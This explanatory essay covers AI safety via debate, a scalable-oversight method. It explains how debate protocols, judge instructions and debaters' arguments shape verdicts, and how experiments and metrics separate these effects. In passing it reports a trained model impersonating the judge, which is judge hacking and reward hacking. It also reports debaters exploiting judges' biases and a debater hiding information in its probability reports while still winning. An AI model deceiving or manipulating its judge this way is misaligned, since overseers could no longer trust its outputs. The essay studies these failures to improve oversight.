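# Do the rules of an AI debate or the debaters' arguments determine the verdict?

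## How a debate between AI systems reaches a verdict

Debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two systems argue over a question and a judge decides which one wins. People can use the decision to check an answer or to train the systems that argued. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks too complicated for a person to judge unaided. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires.

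In the original version, both systems see the question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Later experiments have mostly kept this outline but changed some of the rules, such as who speaks first or what the judge must decide. The full set of rules is called the debate's protocol.

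### A debate about a rectangle

The following debate is invented, but its rules are close to those that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used at Google DeepMind to train a language model on competition mathematics, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The question is what area a rectangle can have if its sides are whole-number lengths and its area and perimeter are the same number.

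Of the two debaters, Alice is the proposer, who must give an answer, and Bob is the critic, who assesses it. (In the DeepMind experiment, one model plays both parts under different instructions.) Alice writes first. She calls the sides a and b, sets ab = 2a + 2b, and rearranges this to (a − 2)(b − 2) = 4. Since 4 is 1 × 4 or 2 × 2, the rectangle measures 3 by 6 or 4 by 4, and its area is 18 or 16.

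Bob reads this and objects that 4 is also (−1) × (−4) and (−2) × (−2). He argues that Alice never considered those cases, so she has not shown that her list is complete. He is right that she left them out. Alice then has one more turn, and replies that the negative factors give sides of 1 and −2, or of 0 and 0, which no rectangle has.

Alice proposes a solution, Bob critiques it, and Alice rebuts the critique. The debate is sequential because each debater reads the previous turn before writing the next. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write their arguments for a round without seeing the other's. Alice's solution can be any length, but critiques and rebuttals are limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the experiment, and debaters who exceed the limit lose reward in proportion to the excess. Both debaters can reason privately before they write, but the judge sees only the solution,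 the critique and the rebuttal.

The rules also limit what counts as evidence. Nobody in this debate has a calculator, a search engine or a way to run code. Alice may rely on standard undergraduate facts, but an advanced theorem counts only if she proves it. When the judge cannot see the text in dispute, debaters usually give evidence by quoting it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave human debaters 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations from a short story, which the software marked as genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, limited AI debaters to 150 words per argument, used a tool to check their quotations against the source, and told the judge to trust only those that matched.

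The judge in the rectangle debate is a smaller language model. It is instructed to choose Alice if her original final answer is correct and Bob if it is not. This decision rule turns a transcript into a verdict. Alice's answer is correct, so under this rule she should win despite the gap Bob found. Suppose the judge reads the transcript eight times and sides with her in seven. Her reward is her share of the votes, r = 7/8 = 0.875, and Bob's is 1 − r = 0.125.

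Judges can also have something at stake. Michael and colleagues scored their human judges by log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who gives the correct answer 80% after two extra rounds scores about −0.42, and one who gives it 95% after four scores about −0.27. Each extra round lowers the score by 0.05, so a judge should ask for one only if it is likely to raise p enough to make up for that.

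### Rules for speaking and rules for deciding

Economists distinguished two parts of such protocols well before anyone applied them to language models. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models a debate as a combination of procedural rules, which fix the order of speech and the kinds of argument each side may raise, and a "persuasion rule", or decision rule, which links the arguments raised to the outcome.

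In the rectangle debate, a different instruction to the judge could change the verdict even if the transcript stayed the same. If the judge were told to reward Alice only if her original solution was complete, Bob would have a decent case, because she skipped the negative factors and added them only after he pointed out the omission. Irving and colleagues suggested another instruction, that the winner is the agent who said "the most useful true thing", but it is unclear how a judge would apply it here.

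In practice, some rules are hard to classify as procedural or not. The DeepMind ban on unproved theorems restricts evidence, as a procedural rule would, but it is part of the judge's instructions. Alice can still cite an unproved theorem, and the ban takes effect only if the judge notices and marks her solution as incorrect.

### Why the judge is weaker, and what its verdict is for

A judge who could reliably solve the problem would have little need for a debate. The hard case is a supervisor who knows less than the AI systems being supervised, and experimenters have to create that gap artificially. Kenton and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model as the judge. It solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own, and the model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Michael and colleagues, and Khan and colleagues, instead withheld the story under debate from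 the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), lay people and a range of weaker models judged debates on little-known technologies, in which each side had three turns of at most 100 words.

A judge who lacks a document may still reason as well as the debaters, and can catch a contradiction between two quotations. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that missing information is therefore a poor stand-in for missing ability.

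One reason to use a model as judge is the amount of text to be read. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that shares its title with the DeepMind paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a long task can fill millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), far more than people can read at the speed training requires. They expect each generation of models to judge the training of the next, while people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. If they are right, much of people's influence over such training will come through the rules.

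In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the kinds that score well more frequent. When the score comes from the verdict, the model also learns from the judge's mistakes, some of which do more harm than others. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones because a model can learn to provoke them. Winning by exploiting the judge's regular errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. For example, when the DeepMind group trained Alice with no opponent, she began inserting comments that pretended to be from the judge.

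After training, the developers use only Alice's first answers and discard Bob and the rebuttals. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are therefore willing to let Bob behave like a zealous defence attorney, and even lie, as long as this improves Alice's answers. In this design, a good verdict rewards the right first answers, whatever the quality of the argument that follows.

### The claim behind the method

Debate relies on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If Alice had answered only 18, Bob would need just one counterexample, the 4 by 4 square, which the judge can check with a multiplication and an addition. To defend her answer, Alice would have to make another false claim, which Bob could then attack. Skilled debaters would in this way narrow a large dispute to a single point that even a weak judge can settle. An analogy with complexity theory suggests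 that debate could in principle settle a very wide range of questions. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

The 2018 paper treats the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others, for example where judges believe what they want to hear or cannot follow the argument. Its one experiment was deliberately simple. Two programs each named a digit for a handwritten numeral hidden from the judge, then took turns revealing its pixels, six in total. The judge, an image classifier, was right 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. With language models, Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct side, and that this advantage grew with their skill. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues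 (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also found an advantage for the correct side across a wider set of tasks, but it did not clearly grow with skill.

Even if lies are easier to refute than to tell, a debater can refute one only if the protocol gives her a turn after it. In the rectangle debate, Bob's critique misleadingly suggested that a correct answer was in doubt. Alice refuted it with a line of arithmetic, which she could do only because she had a second turn. Kenton and colleagues ran most of their 2026 experiments without this second turn, so Bob spoke last and only the judge could refute him.

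### Other formats

The proposer-and-critic format is one of several. In most of the earlier experiments with language models, researchers assigned each debater one of two answers to a question, one correct and one incorrect. This guarantees a dispute and lets the researchers measure how often the truth wins. It also forces one debater to argue for something false, whereas in the 2018 proposal the agents chose their own answers and could choose the same one. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tried open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would itself have given and the other must oppose it. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer. One version of the DeepMind Bob's instructions told him to confirm a correct solution, but his reward of 1 − r rewarded him only when Alice lost votes.

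To measure what an opposing debater adds, Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can question the expert but hears nobody else. The consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time and gets double the space per turn, so that the judge sees as much argument in each round as in a debate. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. Consultancy imitates the worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a system learns to sound right to people who cannot tell whether it is. It is a rather easy baseline for debate to beat, as Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024, because half the consultants are arguing for a false answer. Open consultancy removes that handicap by letting the consultant choose which answer to defend.

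In the remaining baseline, the judge reads the question and answers without debaters. This measures what the judge already knew, and it is often the harder baseline for debate to beat. In the 2024 experiments, debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone when they had access to the same material as the debaters.

### Debates without a judge

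Much of what computer scientists call "multi-agent debate" has no outside judge. In the procedure that Du and colleagues described in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), for example, several copies of a model each propose an answer, read one another's reasoning and revise, usually until they agree. Motger, Oriol and colleagues reviewed 141 studies of multi-agent debate in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) and found that the group itself settled the answer in 52.3% of the designs and a judge did in 39.1%. Among designs that specified how the final answer is reached, majority voting was the most common method, at 46.4%.

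In such a group the speakers also decide the verdict, so an argument works by changing another speaker's mind. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models each agent as counting its neighbours' answers and updating its own belief. It contrasts this with a plain majority vote, which can turn a slight lean towards the right answer into near certainty if enough agents take part. The model describes how agents pool opinions and doesn't include a weaker outsider who must choose between rivals, so we can learn little from its results about debates that have one. The disagreement resolution method of Jiang and colleagues combines the two arrangements. Two models may adopt each other's answers as they talk, and a weak judge rules on whatever agreement or dispute is left.

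Where there is a judge, the outcome can depend on both the protocol and how the debaters use it. Alice won seven of eight votes. If Bob had had the last word, the judge would never have read her reply about the negative factors. If the instructions had demanded a complete proof, she might have lost the debate because of the gap. The verdict might also have changed under the same rules if Alice had answered Bob with indignation instead of arithmetic.

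## What it means for a rule or an argument to determine a verdict

A rule or an argument determines the verdict in Alice's debate to the extent that changing it, with everything else held fixed, would change the verdict. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, takes the same test from a 1996 court ruling on employment discrimination, where the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same."

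A rule or an argument can determine a verdict to different degrees, because a model that judges the same transcript eight times may give different verdicts. The rule or argument usually changes a side's probability of winning, or its share of wins over many debates.

Holding everything else fixed takes some care with rules, because debaters adapt to them. In symbols:

V = J(T, R), where T = D(R)

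V is the verdict, T the transcript and R the rules. J describes how the judge responds to a transcript under given rules, and D describes what the debaters say under those rules. Because R affects both J and D, a rule can change the verdict in two ways. Its direct effect is the change in the verdict when the judge reads the same arguments under a different rule. Its effect through the arguments is the change that occurs because the debaters say something different. In Pearl's hiring example, an applicant's sex might influence the employer directly, or it might affect the applicant's qualifications and therefore the decision, but only the direct effect matters in court.

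Some rules work almost entirely in one of these ways. A 50-word limit can affect the verdict by shortening Bob's critique, even if the judge has never heard of the limit. A tie-breaking rule that only the judge knows about can affect how the judge decides but not what the debaters say.

### A rule that only some people know about

Suppose the organisers of a series of debates introduce a burden-of-proof rule: the critic wins unless the proposer has shown that her answer is correct. Until then, the judge simply picked the side that seemed more likely to be right. The organisers can announce the rule to the debaters, to the judge, to both or to neither, and they run many debates on the same questions in each of the four ways. The proposer wins the following shares of these debates (the numbers are invented):

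| | Debaters don't know the rule | Debaters know the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge doesn't know the rule** | 50% | 41% |
| **Judge knows the rule** | 42% | 30% |

If only the judge knows the rule, the debaters argue as before, but the judge now decides close calls for the critic. If only the debaters know it, the judge decides as before but reads different arguments. The critic might look for missing steps instead of working out a rival answer, and the proposer might use her words to fill gaps in her argument.

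Pearl describes similar situations in business. A firm considering hiding a decision from a competitor needs to know what the decision would achieve if the competitor didn't react, which is like informing only the judge. If the firm instead bluffs the competitor into believing it has made a decision, the competitor reacts to a decision that was never made, which is like informing only the debaters.

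The total effect of the rule is 50 − 30 = 20 percentage points. To find out how much of this is direct, we can move from the top left of the table to the bottom right in two steps, and there are two ways to do it:

- Informing the judge first gives (50 − 42) + (42 − 30), or 8 points of direct effect and 12 through the arguments.
- Informing the debaters first gives (50 − 41) + (41 − 30), or 9 points through the arguments and 11 of direct effect.

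Both calculations are correct. They differ because the proposer loses 8 points from one announcement alone and 9 from the other alone, a total of 17, but loses 20 when both are made. The extra 3 points are an interaction. A critique that lists missing steps does more damage when the judge is looking for missing steps, and this extra damage occurs only with both the new critique and the new way of judging.

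Pearl proves more generally that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of reversing the change. In the example, the reversal starts with everyone informed and then gives the judge the arguments that uninformed debaters would have written, which raises the proposer's share from 30% to 42%. The total effect is therefore −8 − 12 = −20 points. Direct and indirect effects measured from the same starting point are sure to add up to the total only in linear systems, where reversing a change has an equal and opposite effect. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, counts the interaction separately. This splits the 20-point drop into 8 points of direct effect, 9 through the arguments and 3 from the interaction.

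An interaction can also account for the whole effect. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give the example of clownfish, which all start life as males. One male in a group turns into a female, and producing offspring takes both her and a male. A debate rule could work in the same way. Suppose a rule lets debaters attach a code to a quotation to prove that it is genuine, and requires the judge to give extra weight to quotations with a code. If only the debaters know the rule, the codes mean nothing to the judge, and if only the judge knows it, there are no codes to weigh. The rule has no effect until both know it, and then the effect might be large.

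Pearl notes that this kind of effect is hard to measure in patients, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. Debates are easier to study, since an experimenter can have copies of one transcript judged under each rule. This works best when the judge only reads. A judge who also asks questions, as in consultancy, may ask different ones after learning of the rule, which would change the transcript. Informing only the judge would then no longer isolate the direct effect.

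### Is it a sensible question?

It may seem meaningless to ask whether the rules or the arguments determined a verdict if the two always act together. Lewontin (2006) raised this objection about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man lays all the bricks while the other prepares the mortar, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of brick and mortar. For the same reason, we can't say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment. A verdict is like the second wall because it requires both a transcript to judge and a rule for deciding who won.

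A common response is to ask instead how much of the variation in verdicts goes with differences in the rules and how much with differences in the arguments. Lewontin's reply is that the answer depends on which cases are in the sample. In a tournament with one protocol and debaters of every skill level, nearly all the variation would come from the arguments. Much more of it would come from the rules in a tournament with ten protocols and ten copies of the same debater, even if the judge responded to rules and arguments in exactly the same way in both tournaments.

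Lewontin's objection is a good reason to reject a claim such as "the rules were responsible for 40% of this verdict." It doesn't apply to the four percentages in the table, because each is only the result under one combination of announcements. Lewontin also thought the real object of study should be a table like this, which geneticists call a norm of reaction and which lists the result of every combination of genotype and environment.

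The interaction term shows how much the objection matters in a particular case. In the burden-of-proof example it is 3 points out of 20, so we can still say that the direct effect is between 8 and 11 points. In the quotation-codes example the interaction accounts for the whole effect, so there would be no point in asking for separate shares.

The definition has another weakness when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose Bob finds a counterexample that would win under any rule, but the burden-of-proof rule would have given him the verdict anyway. He still wins if we take away only the counterexample or only the rule, so testing one change at a time would suggest that neither mattered. Testing all four combinations of the two avoids this mistake, because Bob loses when he has neither.

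### What the judge already believed

A judge may have a view before the debate begins. Carro and colleagues open their paper with a trial lawyers' maxim that cases are won or lost in jury selection. If B is the judge's prior belief, the verdict becomes V = J(T, R, B). We can test the effect of B in the same way, by asking whether a judge with a different prior belief would have ruled differently on the same transcript under the same rules.

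Carro and colleagues asked each judge to choose between two statements and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The judges then read a debate about the statements and chose again. To see debates change minds in both directions, the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one.

The judge's first answer matters because accuracy after a debate does not show how much the debate helped. Human judges went from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it, a gain of about 16 points. GPT-5.2, one of the AI judges, went from about 84.9% to 90.4% in a version where the researchers did not give it a belief to start from. Its final accuracy was much higher than the people's, but it gained less than 6 points. Because the model had only about 15 points left to gain, the comparison does not prove that debate helped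 it less in every sense.

The debaters in this experiment did not know what the judge believed. If the rules had required telling them, they could have adapted their arguments to the judge's beliefs, and those beliefs would then have affected the verdict through the transcript as well as directly.

### Influence, correctness and good reasons

A rule's influence on how often the proposer wins does not show whether it makes verdicts more accurate. The burden-of-proof rule lowered the proposer's win rate by 20 percentage points. Suppose her answer is correct in 50 of 100 debates, and without the rule she wins 30 of those 50 and 20 of the other 50. The judge is then correct in 60 debates, the 30 she rightly wins and the 30 she rightly loses. With the rule, she wins 30 debates instead of 50. Judge accuracy rises to 80% if the 20 wins she loses were all undeserved, and falls to 40% if they were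 all deserved.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, designed an experiment to separate influence from correctness. They used language models to write debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments, sometimes the correct side's and sometimes the incorrect side's, to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, for example by adding jargon, fallacies or extra length. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

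The rewriting moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that received it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If both sides benefit equally often, a shift like this can change many individual verdicts without changing average accuracy much. An experimenter who measured only accuracy might conclude that the rewriting had no effect.

There are two reasons to be careful with the number. First, Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so the debates were not a random sample of rhetoric. Second, they left the opponent's speeches unchanged. This holds the rest of the debate fixed, as the definition requires, but the opponent was answering the original speech and could not point out a fallacy that the researchers added later. The experiment therefore measures how much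 rhetoric sways a judge when the opponent does not adapt to it, and the effect might be smaller with an opponent who does.

A judge can also be right without a good reason. Suppose the judge of the rectangle debate votes for Alice because she sounds confident. The verdict is correct, but the judge would have voted for her even if her arithmetic had been wrong. A judge has a good reason to the extent that the verdict depends on features of the arguments that bear on the truth. A careful judge might also have good reason to reject a correct answer, for example if Bob had spoken last and raised a plausible objection that the judge couldn't check.

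Good reasons are harder to measure than accuracy. Among the people in the detective experiment who explained their decisions in writing, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This fits the idea that judges do better when they attend to relevant evidence, but people who are good at solving mysteries may simply be more likely to mention physical evidence.

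A debate can reach a correct verdict for good reasons and still leave open which arguments the debater makes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can often win in several ways, and may choose one that also gives the judge some other message. In the protocol the paper analyses, one debater reports a long series of probabilities, each of which must be accurate to within a small margin. By adjusting each report within that margin, the debater can reveal information about an unrelated matter and still win. The total amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This doesn't change the verdict, but it might change the judge's other beliefs.

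### Silence, unbeatable critics and flawless protocols

If neither debater says anything, the judge has only the rules and a prior belief to go on. By the definition, the arguments still help determine the verdict if speaking would have changed it. For example, under the burden-of-proof rule, Alice loses a silent debate that she might have won by presenting her solution.

A critic's silence can also be a result of the rules. In the protocol that Holland and colleagues study, the critic can stop the debate at any step to dispute the other side's latest report. The judge then checks only that report and rules for whichever side is right about it. If the critic never objects, the other side wins. A critic who objects to an accurate report loses, so a competent critic has a reason to object only to inaccurate ones. If such a critic never objects, that is evidence that the reports were accurate,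 and the rules produced this evidence by changing how the critic behaves.

Suppose the critic wins every debate. The judge might be ignoring the transcript and following a rule that the critic always wins. Changing the arguments would then not change the verdict, and the rule alone would determine it. Or the judge might favour critics under any rule, in which case the judge's bias determines the verdict. A third possibility is that the critic always finds the decisive objection. She would then lose if she argued badly, so her arguments determine the verdict even though it never varies. The record of verdicts would be the same in all three cases, so an experimenter can tell them apart only by changing the arguments or the rules and seeing whether the verdict changes.

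Finally, under a flawless protocol, the side that is right would always win. Real protocols fall short, but theorists have proved guarantees that come closer than one might expect. For the questions covered by the protocol that Holland and colleagues study, a debater with a true claim has a strategy that wins with probability at least two-thirds, whatever the opponent does.

If a debate protocol were flawless, anyone who knew its rules and the right answer could predict the verdict before the debate began. The arguments would still matter, because the side with the right answer would win by making a good case and might lose if it said nothing. But the verdict would not depend on which good case that side made or how eloquent the other side was.

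A rule that makes the critic win every time makes the verdict just as predictable as the flawless protocol does. But under the flawless protocol only incorrect answers lose, while the unbeatable critic defeats correct ones too. Designers of debate protocols want the rules and the truth together to determine the verdict, so heavy dependence on the rules is not in itself a fault. A burden-of-proof rule that takes 20 points from the proposer brings a protocol closer to this goal if the answers it defeats are wrong, and moves it further away if they are right.

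## Experimental designs that separate rules from arguments

An experiment may need four sets of debates to separate a rule's direct effect on the verdict from its effect through the arguments, as in the burden-of-proof example. Most experiments use simpler designs that hold part of the debate fixed and vary another part, but each of these designs fails to rule out some explanations.

### Swapping the order on the page

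In a position swap, the judge reads the same speeches twice, and only the order of the two sides changes. The question and the judge's instructions stay fixed.

Suppose Alice and Bob write their arguments simultaneously in 100 debates, and a judge reads each debate twice, once with Alice's arguments printed first and once with Bob's (the numbers are invented). In 70 debates, the same debater wins both times. In 22, the judge picks whoever is printed second both times, and in the other 8, whoever is printed first. Reversing the order therefore changes the winner in 30 of the 100 debates.

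Reporting only how often the second-printed debater won would make the problem look smaller. That debater won 70 of the 140 readings in the stable debates, all 44 in the group of 22, and none of the 16 in the group of 8, for a total of 114 wins in 200 readings, or 57%. If the 30 changes had split 15 to 15, the figure would have been 50%, even though just as many verdicts would have changed.

Some of the 30 changes may have nothing to do with order, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same text. A judge who tossed a coin at every reading would pick the same debater twice in about 50 of 100 debates, whichever debater was printed second in another 25, and whichever was printed first in the remaining 25. Coin tosses would split 30 changes at least as unevenly as 22 to 8 only about 1.6% of the time, so the judge being tested probably leans towards the second position. To find out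 how many of the changes are noise, the researcher would also have to show the judge the same order twice.

Several studies have run such tests on judges that compare pairs of answers instead of debates. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted how often three models changed their preference between two machine-written summaries after a swap. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its preference in 908 comparisons, picking the second text both times in 794 of them and the first text both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed in 142, picking the second text both times in 68 and the first in 38. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second text, by 273 to 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer shown to GPT-4o-mini won on 21 of 29 questions. The two studies measured different things, so their results are only loosely comparable, but the contrast suggests that researchers should measure a judge's position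 bias on their own material instead of relying on published results.

A change of winner after a swap also suggests that the verdict is less reliable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where the swap didn't change their preference, and on 47–51% of the pairs where it did. In the same paper, a simple classifier trained on the judges' internal activations predicted from the first reading whether a swap would change the preference.

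The position swap tests only the order in which the judge reads the speeches. In the rectangle debate, Bob objects that Alice left out the negative factors. If we print his critique before her solution, he is objecting to something the judge has not read. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore swapped the speeches only in its simultaneous debates. For sequential debates, it alternated which model opened and generated new speeches each time. This is a reasonable test of speaking order, but the speeches change along with the order, so it measures the order's total effect rather than its direct effect alone.

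An experiment on speaking order also has to use the same questions in both orders. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, human judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, with that side speaking first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. The gap could come from speaking order, or the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

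### Exchanging sides

A debater can win because it argues well or because it has the easier answer to defend. To tell these apart, researchers make each debater argue for both answers while the question and the rules stay the same.

Suppose Alice wins 8 of 10 debates when she argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. They then switch sides, and she wins 4 of 10. Over the 20 debates, Alice wins 12 (60%), while the side arguing for the claim wins Alice's first 8 plus Bob's 6, or 14 (70%). The side mattered more than the debater here. If they had not switched, we might have attributed Alice's 80% win rate to her skill.

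In Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates, four models met in all six possible pairings on 145 moral and opinion questions. Each pair debated each question twice, switching sides the second time, and the judge read each debate in both orders, which makes 24 verdicts per question. A model's wins are evidence of skill only if they persist when its side and printed position change.

The exchange doesn't show why one answer wins more often. The evidence may favour it, or the judge may have believed it from the start. The exchange also requires the experimenter to assign the sides, so it doesn't suit debates in which the proposer gives her own answer and the critic is free to agree. The same experiments found that models may argue less persuasively for positions they don't hold, so assigning those positions can change the quality of the debate.

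A related design keeps the case and the sides fixed and changes the advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Several models of different ability wrote arguments for each side, and judge models received the same facts with arguments by different advocates. If the verdict changes with the advocate, the arguments made the difference. It is harder to tell whether the verdict should have changed, because the researchers deliberately chose cases that competent lawyers disagreed about, and these have no agreed answer. They want a judge that good arguments can persuade but that doesn't simply side with the better advocate.

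### Rewriting or removing speeches

Researchers can also rewrite one side's speeches and leave the other side's unchanged, as Liu and colleagues did with the detective debates. Because the opponent could not respond to the changes, researchers would need a second version with new replies to measure how much of the effect remains after a response.

It is also hard to change only one feature of a speech. When Liu and colleagues lengthened speeches to test whether judges favour length, they added another supporting reason, so a judge who preferred the longer speech may have been responding to the extra reason rather than the length.

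Removing speeches shows what each part of a transcript contributes. Elasky and colleagues gave judges the same proposed answer in four formats:

- the answer alone
- the answer and the proposer's defence of it
- the answer and the critic's opening stance
- the answer followed by a full debate.

Comparing the last two formats isolates the effect of the later speeches, which made almost no difference in this experiment. Because the proposer's answer is the same in every format, a difference between formats can't come from the proposer solving the problem better in one of them.

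We can remove a speech from a debate in two ways. If we cut the last speech from a finished debate, we learn how much the judge relied on that speech. But the debaters wrote their openings expecting to speak again, so they may have held something back. If we instead tell the debaters in advance that the debate will be shorter and generate a new one, we learn the effect of the shorter rule, including any change in the openings.

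In either case, the longer format gives the judge more text and takes more computing power. To test whether this could explain the benefit of a critic, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own answer. Adding the second consultant made no clear difference with one pair of models and made the judge worse with another, so a second speaker alone did not produce the benefit of a critic.

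None of this tests what speeches do in training. A rebuttal that never changes a verdict might still discourage the critic from bluffing.

### Changing the rule

Elasky and colleagues measured a direct effect of the judge's instructions by changing them after debates about programming problems had finished. The original instructions told the judge to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, demand a concrete failing input before ruling an answer wrong, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. The researchers then deleted all four instructions and had the same model judge the same transcripts again.

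The judge's macro-F1, a 0-to-1 measure of performance, rose from 0.69 to 0.77 when it had read only the proposer's answer and defence (consultancy). It rose only from 0.83 to 0.85 when the judge had read a full debate. The instructions therefore had a sizeable direct effect without a critic and almost none with one, which is an interaction between rules and arguments. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 7, although the debates were unchanged. The researchers removed the four instructions together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

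To measure how a rule affects the verdict by changing the arguments, researchers need to run new debates under that rule, and more than one for each question. Suppose Bob finds the flaw in Alice's solution 30% of the time under either of two rules. If researchers run one debate under each rule, he will find the flaw in only one of the two 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), and the difference will appear to come from the rule.

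Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* takes sampling much further. The researchers compared debates with no critic, with a critic, and with a critic and a rebuttal. For each question they sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They could then simulate a stronger proposer or critic separately by picking the speeches the judge scored best for that player. With over 50,000 speeches per question, at a cost of about $500, they could afford only 28 questions in the main experiment. The design also measures only the total effect of adding a speaker, and it can't show habits a model would learn across many questions in real training.

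### When accuracy misleads

A good design can still give a misleading answer if the results are summarised badly. Suppose a proposer answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and the judge accepts every answer. The judge's accuracy is 70%, even though it detected none of the 30 errors.

Two other measures show this. Both use four counts: correct answers the judge accepts (true positives, TP), correct answers it rejects (false negatives, FN), wrong answers it accepts (false positives, FP) and wrong answers it rejects (true negatives, TN).

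The F1 score measures how well the judge picks out one kind of answer, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the scores for correct and incorrect answers:

F1 for correct answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for incorrect answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

macro-F1 = (F1 for correct answers + F1 for incorrect answers) / 2

For the judge who accepts everything, TP = 70, FP = 30 and the other two counts are 0. The F1 scores are 140/170 = 0.82 for correct answers and 0/30 = 0 for incorrect ones, so macro-F1 is 0.41.

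The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the verdicts track the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 for one who is always wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For this judge, the numerator is 70 × 0 − 30 × 0 = 0. The denominator is also 0, because the judge never rejects anything, so the coefficient is strictly undefined, but by convention it counts as 0.

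The following table compares this judge with two others on the same 100 answers:

| | Accepts everything | Tosses a coin | Detects some errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (TP) | 70 | 35 | 50 |
| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 0 | 35 | 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
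| MCC | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

The judge who detects errors and the judge who accepts everything have the same accuracy. Their macro-F1 scores differ, but macro-F1 also ranks the judge who tosses a coin above the one who accepts everything, although neither can tell right from wrong. Only the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) gives both the coin-tossing judge and the judge who accepts everything a score of 0.

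The choice of metric matters when comparing rules, because a rule can make a judge more willing to accept answers without making it better at telling good ones from bad. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer, which would raise accuracy whenever most answers are right. Kenton and colleagues chose the MCC for their training experiment partly because it falls whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh. They treated a fall in the MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking.

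The MCC also depends on how many answers are correct. The judge in the last column accepts 5 in 7 correct answers and rejects 2 in 3 wrong ones. If the proposer improves until 95 of 100 answers are correct and the judge keeps the same rates, the MCC drops from 0.36 to 0.18. A researcher could mistake this drop for judge hacking. The distortion was probably small in the DeepMind experiment, where the debate-trained model peaked at about 75% accuracy, but it could be serious with a proposer that is nearly always right.

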